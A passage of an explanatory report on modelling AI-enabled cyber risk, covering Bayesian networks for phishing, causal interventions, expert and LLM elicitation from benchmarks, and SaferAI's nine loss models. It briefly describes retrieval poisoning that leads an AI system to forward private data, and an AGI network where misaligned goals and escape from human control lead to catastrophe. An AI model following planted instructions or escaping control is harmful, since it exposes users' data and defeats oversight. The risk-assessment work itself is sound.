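Their illustrative network adds Technical Email Filtering and ends at whether an employee opens a malicious email.

A simplified version with mostly invented numbers shows how evidence moves through such a graph. In it, half of all attackers have AI that writes at expert level, and a fifth of all attackers are skilled, regardless of which AI they have. The attacker's AI and skill both affect how convincing the email is.

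| Chance that the email is convincing | Skilled attacker | Unskilled attacker |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes at expert level | 90% | 80% |
| AI does not | 70% | 10% |

Half of the defenders adapt quickly, and their filters stop 90% of malicious emails, while the other half adapt slowly and stop 50%. Employees open 54% of the convincing emails that reach them and 12% of the others. The first rate comes from an experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, in which people clicked on targeted emails from a fully automated AI system about as often as on emails by human experts. The second is the click rate for ordinary phishing emails in the same experiment.

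| What the modeller knows | Chance that an employee opens the email |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 10.2% |
| AI does not write at expert level | 6.4% |
| AI writes at expert level | 13.9% |
| AI writes at expert level, defenders adapt slowly | 23.2% |
| AI writes at expert level, defenders adapt quickly | 4.6% |

Expert-level AI more than doubles the risk, but quick defenders facing it still do better than average defenders facing attackers without it.

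Observing an effect also changes the probability of its causes. If an employee opened the email, the probability that the attacker had expert-level AI rises from 50% to 69%. If investigators then learn that the attacker was skilled, that probability falls to 55%, because a skilled attacker could well have written a convincing email unaided. Attacker skill and AI were independent until someone observed their common effect. An investigator who counts every convincing email as a sign of AI will overestimate how much attackers use it.

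This version has no arrow from Lure Credibility to the filter, so the filter stops convincing and crude emails equally often. That is probably false. If it stopped only 50% of convincing emails but still 70% of crude ones on average, the risk with expert-level AI would be 23% instead of 14%.

Jackson and colleagues match each part of the network to a kind of evidence. Capability tests can inform the nodes for writing and automation, and threat intelligence can show who is attacking and how. For the defenders, they suggest measuring how long an attack takes to contain, how often organisations update their detection models, and what good defences cost. The researchers who ran the email experiment also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, detected 97.25% of phishing emails without a false alarm. If every company had a filter that good, the 13.9% would fall to 1.3%. But few companies may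 have installed anything like it, so the graph should include the cost and likelihood of proper use as well as the detector's score.

The final node is a probability per email, so a forecast of incidents also needs the number of emails. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted 1,130,393 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as five years earlier. This increase shows that attackers can multiply the harm even if the chance that a single email works stays the same. The count does not measure how much of the increase came from AI.

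### Starting from hazards instead

The phishing network covers one known threat. Wisakanto and colleagues start from the AI system and search for threats. Their taxonomy has four categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to, and where in society harm could occur. Assessors go through the categories one element at a time, imagining that element at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same. They also ask what could go wrong because of the system's strengths and because of its weaknesses. For example, a system that plans well but misunderstands safety rules could carry out an unsafe plan effectively.

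For each hazard they find, the assessors trace a path to harm. For example, an attacker might plant a doctored document in the library that an AI system uses to answer questions. When someone asks an ordinary question, the system retrieves the false content and then forwards private data to an outsider. Assessors can work forwards from the system's abilities, as in an event tree, or backwards from the loss of privacy, as in a fault tree. They then assign the scenario to one of six severity bands and to a likelihood band.

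Wisakanto and colleagues sacrifice some precision for breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They treat Bayesian networks as optional for clusters of related paths. Under their method, assessors who disagree examine each other's reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate. This is a sensible precaution for a safety review, but adding up such estimates to forecast yearly losses would give too high a total. The two methods work well in sequence, with assessors using the hazard search to choose which threats to model with their own network.

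### A network for something that has never happened

The AGI essay applies a Bayesian network to a catastrophe without precedent. The network has 11 yes-or-no nodes, organised partly like a criminal case. To cause an existential catastrophe, a misaligned AGI must exist and must have the means (enough power), the motive (misaligned goals) and the opportunity (a way around human control). Another node represents whether people want to build and deploy it. For each year, the author enters the inputs as distributions and runs the network 10,000 times. The estimated probability of catastrophe is 1.7% (±1.25 percentage points) by 2070 and 6.5% (±4.3 percentage points) by 2100.

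No record of past catastrophes can confirm these figures, but much of the structure follows from logic. The final node has five causes and therefore 32 combinations, 30 of which get a probability of zero because a necessary condition is missing. The other two require judgement and are set at 95% if people want to deploy the AGI and 10% if they do not.

Judgement matters more at the other end of the graph. The author puts a 20% probability on society's systems being vulnerable enough for an AGI to cause a catastrophe, and recommends further research on that number. Doubling it to 40% would double the final estimate. The published margins reflect only the ranges the author chose for the inputs, so they don't account for a missing arrow. For an event like this, the network is more useful for finding the assumptions that matter than for its headline percentage.

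### Observing a variable and changing it

The essay also sets the node "AGI built" to true, which raises the probability of catastrophe by 2070 from 1.7% to 5.3%. This treats the node as an observation, so the 5.3% reflects both the effects of building an AGI and the evidence that a workable design exists. The existence of such a design had a probability of only 65% in the network, and it makes misaligned goals and escape from control more probable.

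Judea Pearl's do-operator distinguishes observing a filter from installing one. P(harm | filter) is the probability of harm among companies that happen to have a filter. P(harm | do(filter)) is the probability of harm if someone installs filters everywhere, whatever each company would have chosen. To calculate the second probability, the modeller deletes every arrow that points into the filter node, sets the node to "yes", and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged.

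Suppose attackers heavily target half of all companies. Of those companies, 80% have bought a filter, compared with 20% of the others. The filter halves the yearly chance of a breach in both groups.

| Yearly chance of a breach | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily targeted companies | 20% | 40% |
| Other companies | 2% | 4% |
| All companies, as observed | 16.4% | 11.2% |
| All companies, if someone sets the filter | 11% | 22% |

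The observed rates make the filter look harmful, because companies with filters are mostly companies under attack. The two calculations differ only in their weights:

P(breach | filter) = 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%

P(breach | do(filter)) = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%

The first line weights each group by its share of the companies that have filters, and the second by its share of all companies. The overall breach rate is 13.8% with today's mix of companies, so a rule requiring filters everywhere would lower it by 2.8 percentage points.

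More data of the same kind would not settle the matter. Suppose instead that filters attract attackers, perhaps because they signal that a company has something worth stealing. The arrow now runs from the filter to the targeting. Every number in the table stays the same, but a rule requiring filters would *raise* the breach rate to 16.4%. An ordinary Bayesian network can reproduce the data with its arrows in either direction, but a forecaster who wants to predict what a safeguard would do needs arrows that represent causes. A trial that assigned filters at random would measure the effect directly, because only chance would determine which companies had one. The forecaster would still need causal assumptions to apply the result to other companies or to an untried safeguard.

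If a node has no causes in the graph, observing its value and intervening to set it give the same probabilities for the other nodes. In the AGI network, one such node is whether the AGI's dangerous features are hidden from the people who would deploy it. With the central values in the essay's tables, ensuring that those features are visible cuts the probability of catastrophe by 2070 from about 1.6% to 0.2%. This seems to strongly support research into how AI systems work inside, but the result depends heavily on one table entry, which gives only a 1% chance that people would want an AGI they knew to be misaligned and uncontrollable. The author calls the table entries speculative.

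### Five steps that are not independent

If an attack has five steps and each succeeds half the time, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds 0.5⁵ ≈ 3% of the time. Suppose instead that half the attackers are experts who succeed at each step with probability 0.9, and half are novices who succeed with probability 0.1. Averaged over all attackers, the success rate for each step is still one half. But experts complete the attack 59% of the time and novices almost never do, so the overall rate is about 30%, nearly ten times as high.

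Multiplying the average success rates is a mistake because most attackers who get past step one are experts. Of the attackers who reach step two, 82% succeed at it, and of those who reach step five, 90% do. An event tree gives the correct 30% if each branch uses the success rate of the attackers who reach it. A Bayesian network gives the same result if it has an extra node for attacker skill, with arrows to all five steps.

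The extra node also changes which safeguards look useful. If a company could keep all novices away from its AI model and so stop their attacks, the number of successful attacks would hardly fall, because novices account for about one success in 59,000. A forecaster who assumed independence would expect it to fall by half. AI uplift that raises novices' chance of success at every step from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the overall success rate only from 30% to 31%, while uplift that raises it to 0.9 doubles the overall rate to 59%.

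AI capability is a shared cause of several variables in a risk model. Jackson and colleagues observe that an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. A risk model that treats the two as independent therefore gets the overall probability wrong. The same mistake is possible in the AGI network, where a workable design helps cause four of the five conditions for catastrophe. Multiplying the separate probabilities of those conditions would give about 0.5% for 2070, a third of the network's estimate.

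The risk from repeated attempts also depends on how the attempts are related. Suppose 1% of first phishing attempts succeed. If later attempts are independent and equally likely to work, an attacker who makes ten has a 9.6% chance of at least one success. Touzet and colleagues object that attackers learn from failure, so this assumption underestimates the risk of an eventual breach. If the success rate rises by one percentage point per attempt, the chance is 43%. Dependence can also lower the risk. If one target in a hundred always falls for phishing and the rest never do, the chance stays at 1% after ten attempts on the same target. The success rate of first attempts is 1% in all three cases, so measuring it doesn't show which case applies.

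### Large tables and many correlations

The simplest way to shrink the 1,024-entry table of a node with ten yes-or-no causes is to group the causes. If five of them determine the strength of the attack and the other five the strength of the defence, those two nodes need 32 probabilities each and the final node needs four, for a total of 68. The individual causes can then affect the outcome only through the two summaries, so the model cannot represent a flaw that matters only in combination with one particular defence.

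Another remedy is the noisy-OR rule, under which each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the effect. Ten causes require only ten probabilities, or eleven if the effect can also happen without any of them. The rule suits a company with several separate weaknesses, any of which could let an attacker in, but it is wrong for an attack that succeeds only when several conditions are met together.

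Many modellers also reduce each node to success or failure, as in the nine cyber models based on Murray and colleagues' method. This keeps the probability tables small but leaves out partial successes, such as an intruder who steals some of the data before someone notices.

The number of correlations grows more slowly than the size of the tables, but it still becomes large. Among n parameters there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters have ten possible correlations and ten have 45. Today's data can't support estimates of all 45. If a single shared cause, such as attacker skill, accounts for most of the correlation, the model can replace them with ten links, one to each parameter. Jackson and colleagues caution that modeling dependence explicitly can introduce new parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. Even so, a rough guess about a shared cause is usually better than assuming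 independence, which is also a guess and made the estimate in the five-step example wrong by a factor of nearly ten.

### Attackers and defenders who adapt

Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, but modellers can still represent feedback by giving every node a date. The filter in spring affects the attackers' methods in summer, which affect the filter in autumn, so no arrow points back in time. This is called a time-indexed network, or a dynamic Bayesian network.

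In a simple model, a phishing filter either catches the current kind of phishing email or misses it. While it catches them, attackers have a 30% chance each quarter of finding a new kind that it misses. While it misses them, defenders have a 50% chance each quarter of catching up. After about a year, the chance that the filter is failing in a given quarter settles at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 37.5%. If AI doubles the attackers' chance to 60%, the failure rate rises to about 55%. If AI also doubles the defenders' chance, the rate returns to 37.5%. A causal graph that covers only a single moment could include the attackers' improvement but miss the defenders' response.

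Linking each quarter to the one before it requires more probabilities, and they are harder to estimate. Five yes-or-no nodes that each depend on all five from the previous quarter need 160 probabilities, even if the same rules apply in every quarter, and they probably won't, given how fast AI is improving. The AGI essay instead runs an ordinary network once per year, with inputs that change over time. Nothing that happens in one simulated year affects the next, so a near-disaster in 2050 could not make people more careful in 2051. The essay leaves such effects to a future dynamic version.

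In an agent-based simulation, the modeller writes rules for individual attackers and defenders, such as "switch targets after three failures", and lets thousands of them interact. Feedback loops then arise without special treatment, and so can effects that nobody planned, such as attackers moving together to the companies that update last. But each rule is an assumption about behaviour that needs supporting evidence. Tracing why the simulation produced a result, or inferring the likely cause of an observed attack, is also much harder than in a Bayesian network.

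A simpler alternative is to keep the graph static and redraw it often, though participants in the *Open Problems* workshop worried that risk modelling has too few people and too little money to keep up. For forecasts of a few months, a static graph that reflects current defences is probably good enough. Over several years, the relative speed of attackers and defenders can matter more than any single step of the attack, and a static graph can't represent it.

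## Turning a benchmark score into a probability for each step

A causal graph may have an arrow from AI capability to the success of an attack step, but someone still has to estimate how strong the effect is. Nobody has records of how often criminals succeed with AI models at different benchmark scores, so most published risk models use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from people who know a field.

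Murray and colleagues describe such a procedure in detail. Trials that compare people working with and without AI would give more direct evidence, but they are expensive and their results are soon out of date. A benchmark is cheap to run on every new model, but experts must then judge what success in an artificial test implies about a real crime.

### Choosing a benchmark and ranking its tasks

A suitable benchmark has tasks that resemble the step in question, is trusted by other researchers, and is not yet saturated. Murray and colleagues also want realistic tasks that they can rank by difficulty. They want a fixed scoring rule as well, because scores from an AI judge would change whenever someone updated the judge.

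Few benchmarks qualify. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), which applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, uses only two of the more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks it examined. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to report flaws. Neither tests social engineering, so experts have to estimate the success of a phishing campaign from an AI model's skill at breaking software.

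Cybench measures each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team needed. This measure is noisy because a task can take a long time just by being tedious. BountyBench has no reliable measure, so the researchers had a language model rank its tasks in four ways. The model scored each task separately, estimated how long a person would need, repeatedly picked the easiest remaining task, and repeatedly picked the hardest. A Borda count then combined the four rankings, ordered from easiest to hardest, by adding up each task's positions. For example, a task ranked second, third, first and second gets 8 points, and a higher total means a harder task. A cybersecurity expert independently ranked some of the tasks as a check.

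Once tasks are ranked by difficulty, a single task can represent a level of capability. The researchers choose about five tasks, spread evenly from easy to hard, and replace any that overlap too much. AI models fail some easy tasks and solve some hard ones, so their place in the ranking is approximate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of Cybench, was treated as able to do every task up to Labyrinth Linguist.

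The mapping ends at the benchmark's hardest task, so a model that barely solves the whole benchmark gets the same estimates as a much more capable one. Benchmarks saturate so quickly that models can reach this limit soon after the experts finish the mapping.

### Two rounds and four answers

For each chosen task, the experts suppose that it is the hardest task an AI model can solve, meaning that the model succeeds more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group with full access to the model could develop the malware. They should consider everything else that such a model could probably do. They also assume that the previous step of the attack succeeded, which in principle accounts for the greater skill of the attackers who get that far.

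Studies like this traditionally use the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts give estimates and reasons independently, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers, often until they converge. Murray and colleagues use a variant called IDEA, for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Each expert studies the material and makes a first estimate alone. The group then discusses its disagreements, and each expert estimates again. The researchers combine the second estimates mathematically, so the experts do not have to reach a consensus.

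In each round, an expert gives four numbers: the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the true value lies inside the range. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence. The range describes uncertainty about an average, not variation between targets. An expert could be fairly sure that break-ins succeed between 20% and 30% of the time on average, even if they succeed 1% of the time against banks and 60% of the time against dentists.

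The baseline also needs estimates, which the researchers make from incident data and case studies and an outside expert reviews. To test whether a review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues altered three of the 12 probabilities in one model and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three. For one step, they had changed 50% to 85%, and the reviewer called this a little high and suggested about 60%. The reviewer may simply have disagreed with the original 50%, but a higher estimate is also what one would expect if the false number had influenced the correction.

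### Fitting a distribution to the answers

The researchers fit a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, to each probability. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched to run from a lowest value a to a highest value b. If m is the most likely value, then

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose an expert thinks that between 100 and 1,200 groups would carry out an attack, most likely 200. The mean is (100 + 800 + 1,200) / 6 = 350, and there is a 78% chance that the true number is above 200. A model that used only the most likely values would understate the total, and multiplying several such values would increase the error. If the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per success were independent and all skewed like this, the expected loss would be 5.4 times the product of the three most likely values. This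 mistake is easy to make because people tend to report the most likely value when asked for a best guess.

That calculation treats 100 and 1,200 as absolute limits. If the expert is only 80% confident in the range, the two values are better treated as the 10th and 90th percentiles. The fitted curve then extends to about 2,700, and its mean is nearly 600. Accounting for the expert's confidence therefore raises the estimate by about two thirds, though that confidence may be the hardest of the four numbers for the expert to give.

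A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the variables. In each run, it picks one expert at random and uses only that expert's distributions. Suppose one expert expects 100 groups and a 10% success rate, and another expects 1,000 groups and a 40% success rate. With one attempt per group, they predict 10 and 400 successes, or 205 on average. Averaging their inputs first would give 550 groups, a 25% success rate and only about 138 successes.

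### One benchmark and one variable

The team had piloted the approach on a smaller scale in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Experts estimated a single variable, the chance that a cybercrime group successfully creates and deploys malware against a large company. The baseline was 25%. Of 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers discarded responses from two experts who had misunderstood what was being asked. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes for each of five Cybench tasks. Their final estimates for the first four tasks were as follows.

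| Hardest task the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |

Taking both groups together, the researchers concluded that the AI models of the time raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that saturated Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

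Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that the puzzles are isolated and tidy while real malware development is messy, so even an AI that excels at puzzles would add little. If every other step stayed the same, group A's estimate for the fourth task would imply about 2.3 times as many successful attacks, and group B's about 1.3 times as many. Testing AI models on more puzzles would not resolve the disagreement. Murray and colleagues call this problem the inference gap and recommend tests that resemble the real steps more closely.

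Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together. One expert in group A estimated 40% for the fourth task, then moved to 55% after talking with colleagues who had started at 55% and 60%. Agreement after discussion is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, because one persuasive argument can produce it. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

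### Nine experts and 50 estimates each

For the later study, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They considered one scenario, in which a capable criminal group breaks into a small or medium-sized company, steals its data and encrypts the originals for ransom. Each expert estimated ten variables at five capability levels, giving a range and written reasons for each of the 50 estimates. A second round followed. The work took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post by SaferAI, which led the research.

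Murray and colleagues found that the experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Some of the growth probably reflects real uncertainty about AI models that did not exist yet. But a probability also can't go above 100%. If a step already succeeds 60% of the time, the estimates of two experts who both expect AI to help can differ by a factor of 1.7 at most, while estimates of the number of attackers have no such limit.

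The resulting distribution for the total loss was so skewed that its mean was above the 75th percentile of the simulated values. With only nine experts, one very high estimate can cause this. If eight expect losses of $10 million and the ninth expects $500 million, the average is $64 million, more than six times what the other eight expect.

The experts' ranges were an unreliable guide to who might be wrong. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range, but the correlation between an expert's distance from the group's average and the width of their range averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's value with AI was only a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for a variable at all five capability levels. These answers might be opinions, but they might also be slips, which are hard to avoid in 50 similar questions.

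Estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the experts found real vulnerabilities more informative than puzzles or because the five BountyBench tasks covered a wider range of difficulty.

### Estimating the total directly

In the comments on SaferAI's post, a critic suggests describing a new AI model to experts and asking them to estimate the yearly damage directly. Their estimates can account for profitable attacks attracting more attackers, or heavy losses making companies improve their defences, which a model that multiplies fixed factors leaves out. The critic also objects to counting agreement on narrow questions as an advantage. If experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree with how the organisers combined the steps, which the procedure doesn't reveal.

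SaferAI replies that its experts found narrow questions easier, and that three studies from 1988 to 1996 support breaking estimates down. Experts may also each imagine a different scenario when asked a question as broad as yearly damage. A single total would not show which step of the attack a defender should work on.

The critic seems right that most of the difficulty lies in combining the steps. Nobody has tested the two approaches against each other on AI risk. SaferAI wants to use both, and to use the direct estimates to find where its models are unrealistic. Collecting those estimates would take little effort compared with the 50 questions the experts already answer.

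### Language models in place of experts

Repeating the human study for all nine scenarios would cost about $90,000 and take more than 16 months if done one scenario at a time. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used language models, called LLM estimators, in place of human experts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. For each question, it first analysed the benchmark task and then estimated the variable. The researchers used only one round of estimates because a second did not noticeably improve the results. A human expert checked the output for implausible values.

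The researchers compared the LLM estimators with the nine human experts on the ransomware scenario. The LLMs' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their quantity estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences multiply, so if three quantities are each half as large, the total is an eighth as large. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was much higher than the LLMs', in places by more than a factor of ten.

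The LLM estimators sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one. This should not happen, because under the question's assumptions the AI can also do every easier task. Their estimates may have reflected how relevant each task looked. The human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have made it easier to keep their answers in order, so the format could explain part of their consistency.

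The five simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, and their uncertainty did not grow steadily with AI capability. In some of the other scenarios, their ranges were narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, which can lower the mean even when the most likely value rises. Suppose the baseline is the earlier PERT example, with a mean of 350. If an LLM estimator raises the most likely value from 200 to 250 but gives a range of 150 to 400, the mean falls to 258. In the model, AI would then reduce the number of attackers by about a quarter, although the estimator expected an increase.

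### Whether LLM estimates can be trusted

The case for LLM estimators is mainly practical. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, estimate that a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months and that an LLM panel costs about a thousandth as much as a human one. Researchers can also change one piece of evidence and question an LLM again to see how much that evidence matters, which is harder with human experts because they get tired and remember their earlier answers.

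Accuracy is harder to establish because nobody can observe the true values. Murray and colleagues summarise four indirect tests that Quarks, Tlaie Boria and colleagues (2025) ran for SaferAI. The LLM estimator could judge the difficulty of Cybench tasks from their descriptions, and it generally estimated more uplift for harder tasks. Its estimates changed in sensible directions when attackers became more skilled or defences stronger, and they closely matched those of one of two human groups. In a separate check, estimates based on Cybench and on BountyBench differed by at most 3.6 percentage points for AI models with known scores on both. Estimates that are consistently too low could still produce all of these results.

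Lorenz and Fritz later ran a more systematic test with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. They hid one score in a table of benchmark results and asked a panel of five simulated experts to predict it from the others. The correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 on three cybersecurity benchmarks. When the researchers removed the names and descriptions of the AI systems and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench dropped to about zero or below.

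The models may have seen the answers in their training data. Lorenz and Fritz's stronger evidence against this is that BountyBench and CyberGym, the third benchmark, came out after both models' training data ended, and the correlations there were just as high. They also argue that a model with memorised Cybench results would have done well without the names, but this isn't convincing, since a model would need the names to recall what it had memorised.

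They also repeated the 2025 pilot with LLM panels. The estimates of the two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by only 5.0 points, while Claude Opus 4.1's differed by 12.8 points and indicated higher risk. GPT-5.1's closeness to group A is weaker support than it seems, because when two human groups are so far apart, an estimator has a good chance of being close to one of them. Also, for at least two of the five tasks, group B's answer was the average of just two people. The estimator of Quarks and colleagues resembled the more cautious human experts, whereas GPT-5.1 was closest to the less cautious group. So the choice of language model and prompt can apparently determine which human experts the estimates agree with.

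Lorenz and Fritz tested only success rates and probabilities. SaferAI's estimators already agreed with people on probabilities but differed from them widely on quantities, which remain untested.

The simulated experts are also less independent than they look. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five cybersecurity personas with five identical "superforecasters", the estimates moved by only 2 to 3 points. Five personas of one language model share the same training data and probably many of the same errors, so their agreement shouldn't narrow a forecast's uncertainty much. SaferAI's method is also circular in that it uses language models to rank the BountyBench tasks, write the expert profiles and analyse each task before estimating. The same mistaken idea about what makes hacking difficult could affect several of these stages, and comparing their outputs would not expose it.

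Social scientists who use language models to simulate survey participants have a similar problem. Hullman and Broska (2026) report little consensus on what evidence would show that such substitutes are valid. Agreement with human experts can't establish that risk estimates are valid, because the experts may also be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that most forecasters had overestimated how well novices would do in a laboratory trial, with or without AI.

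Lorenz and Fritz propose that people estimate the core quantities of a risk model and LLMs fill in the less critical parts. In SaferAI's comparison, human experts disagree most about the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage per attack, and LLM estimates also differ most from the experts' on these variables. This suggests that they are the ones worth paying people to estimate.

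## Forecasting losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks

Few published models translate benchmark scores into dollar losses. SaferAI's nine cyber models do, using estimates of each variable from human experts and LLMs.

### Nine attackers and their targets

Each model covers one combination of attacker, target and type of attack. The researchers graded attackers on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation. The lowest level is a hobbyist with a few days and up to $1,000 to spend, and the highest is a state that can assign a thousand specialists to one operation for years. The researchers kept combinations that are common or at least realistic and in which they expected AI to make a difference.

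| Attacker | Target | Attack | Expected loss with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small and medium companies | Invoice fraud through phishing | Higher (largest rise) |
| Lone professional or tiny group | Small organisations with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| Lone professional or tiny group | Small and medium companies | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
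| Criminal group of about ten | Banks, shops, telecom companies | Overloading a service until it fails | Higher |
| Criminal group of about ten | Small and medium companies | Ransomware | Higher |
| Criminal group of about ten | Large companies | Ransomware | Lower |
| State with strong cyber forces | Regional electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| State with strong cyber forces | Major electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
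| Leading cyber state | Weapons manufacturer | Espionage | Lower |

The ransomware and sabotage scenarios come in pairs that differ mainly in the size of the target. The researchers wanted to see whether AI would let attackers move up to larger and better-defended victims.

The baseline is a world in which attackers' AI could not solve even the easiest task on either benchmark. For the forecasts with AI, the researchers assume that every attacker in a scenario has full access to the system and uses it fully. The results therefore estimate risk at a given level of capability and don't apply to any particular year.

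### From four factors to a yearly loss

All nine models use the same equation:

expected annual loss = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose 20 actors each make 10 attempts a year, 10% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000. That makes 200 attempts, 20 successes and a yearly loss of $10 million. If AI multiplied these four factors by 1.5, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.1, the yearly loss would rise to $29.7 million.

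| Factor | Baseline | Multiplier | With AI | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 20 | 1.5 | 30 | 37% |
| Attempts per actor | 10 | 1.2 | 12 | 17% |
| Chance of success | 10% | 1.5 | 15% | 37% |
| Loss per success | $500,000 | 1.1 | $550,000 | 9% |
| Expected annual loss | $10 million | 2.97 | $29.7 million | 100% |

Each multiplier is modest, but together they almost triple the loss. The paper also reports two partial results. Efficacy uplift, the factor by which the chance of success rises, is 1.5 here. Volume uplift, the factor by which the number of attacks rises, is 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8.

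The researchers modelled the chance of success separately, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It lists 14 tactics, or intermediate aims, such as getting into a network, moving through it and taking data out. For each scenario, the researchers selected the tactics whose failure would end the attack and multiplied their probabilities of success, each conditional on success in the earlier ones. The 10% in the example might come from three tactics with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50%. If AI raised the first to 75% and left the others unchanged, the overall chance would rise to 15%.

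AI cannot add much to a stage that already succeeds nearly every time. To save the experts' time, the researchers left any probability of 85% or more at its baseline value. Each such stage lowers the estimated overall chance of success by at most 15%.

At some stages, attackers can choose between methods. If two independent methods each work 30% of the time, an attacker who can try both succeeds 51% of the time, compared with 30% for an attacker who can try only one. The models can represent either case.

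The researchers considered modelling a specific company network in detail, but no single network represents the others, and data at that level are scarce. Using broad tactics instead keeps the number of estimates manageable but makes each one harder. For example, an attacker may have to move between machines many times, and an expert has to give one probability for all of those moves together.

### Dividing the credit between factors

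The last column of the table comes from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A factor's contribution in dollars depends on the order in which the factors change. Increasing the number of actors first adds $5 million to the loss (from $10 million to $15 million), while increasing it last adds $9.9 million (from $19.8 million to $29.7 million). A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over all 24 possible orders of the four factors.

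SaferAI's researchers apply the method to the logarithm of the loss. Multiplying by 1.5 always adds 0.405 to the logarithm, whatever has changed before, so every order gives the same answer. If m is a factor's multiplier, its share is

share of factor i = ln mᵢ / (|ln m₁| + |ln m₂| + |ln m₃| + |ln m₄|)

For the number of actors, the share is 0.405 / 1.089, or 37%. The vertical bars make every term in the sum positive, so a factor that AI lowers gets a negative share.

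A safeguard that kept the number of actors at 20 would lower the loss to $19.8 million, preventing about half of the added $19.7 million, even though the number of actors has a logarithmic share of 37%. The savings from holding each of the four factors fixed in turn add up to more than the whole increase, because each factor magnifies the others. The logarithmic shares are useful for comparing scenarios, but a company choosing between safeguards should change one factor at a time and recalculate the loss.

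### Results for late-2025 AI and for saturated benchmarks

The researchers ran each model at two levels of capability. The lower level represents the best AI systems of late 2025, which on Cybench meant Claude Sonnet 4.5. On BountyBench, the best published result came from an OpenAI coding agent that had found five vulnerabilities, with difficulty ranks of 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, so the researchers treated the agent as able to do those 14 and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of them. At the higher level, the AI solves the hardest tasks the researchers selected from each benchmark.

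With late-2025 AI, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for amateur phishing, where the LLM estimators thought AI already helped with writing personal emails and gathering information about targets. The expected loss rose further with AI able to saturate the benchmarks. The estimators often described a bottleneck that AI would get past between these two capability levels. For example, they thought late-2025 AI couldn't give useful help with the most sophisticated part of sabotaging a major electricity company, but that AI able to saturate the benchmarks probably could.

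No single factor was the main driver across the scenarios. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest factor, because the estimators expected that attackers who made more attempts would run short of infrastructure and attract the police. In the scenario of data theft by lone professionals, AI lowered the modelled chance of success, but volume uplift was among the highest of the nine scenarios, and the expected loss rose.

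The paired scenarios showed no consistent difference between large and small targets. In the ransomware scenarios, the number of criminal groups attacking small companies rose, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. In the electricity company scenarios, the number of attackers rose more for the large target, but the number of successful attacks rose more for the small one. The method also works poorly for attacks that nobody attempts today, because multiplying a baseline of zero attackers always gives zero. Someone has to estimate the new number directly.

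In almost every scenario, the distribution of the expected loss grew wider as capability increased. The researchers tested how much the distribution would change if they knew one of the four factors exactly, and all four mattered about equally, so better data on attackers alone, or on losses alone, would leave most of the uncertainty.

### Why the modelled risk fell in two scenarios

The two exceptions were espionage by a leading cyber state and ransomware against large companies. The LLM estimators' rationale for the first was that AI tools of the time would hinder highly skilled spies and might mislead them. Their rationale for the ransom payments criminals would get from large companies was similar.

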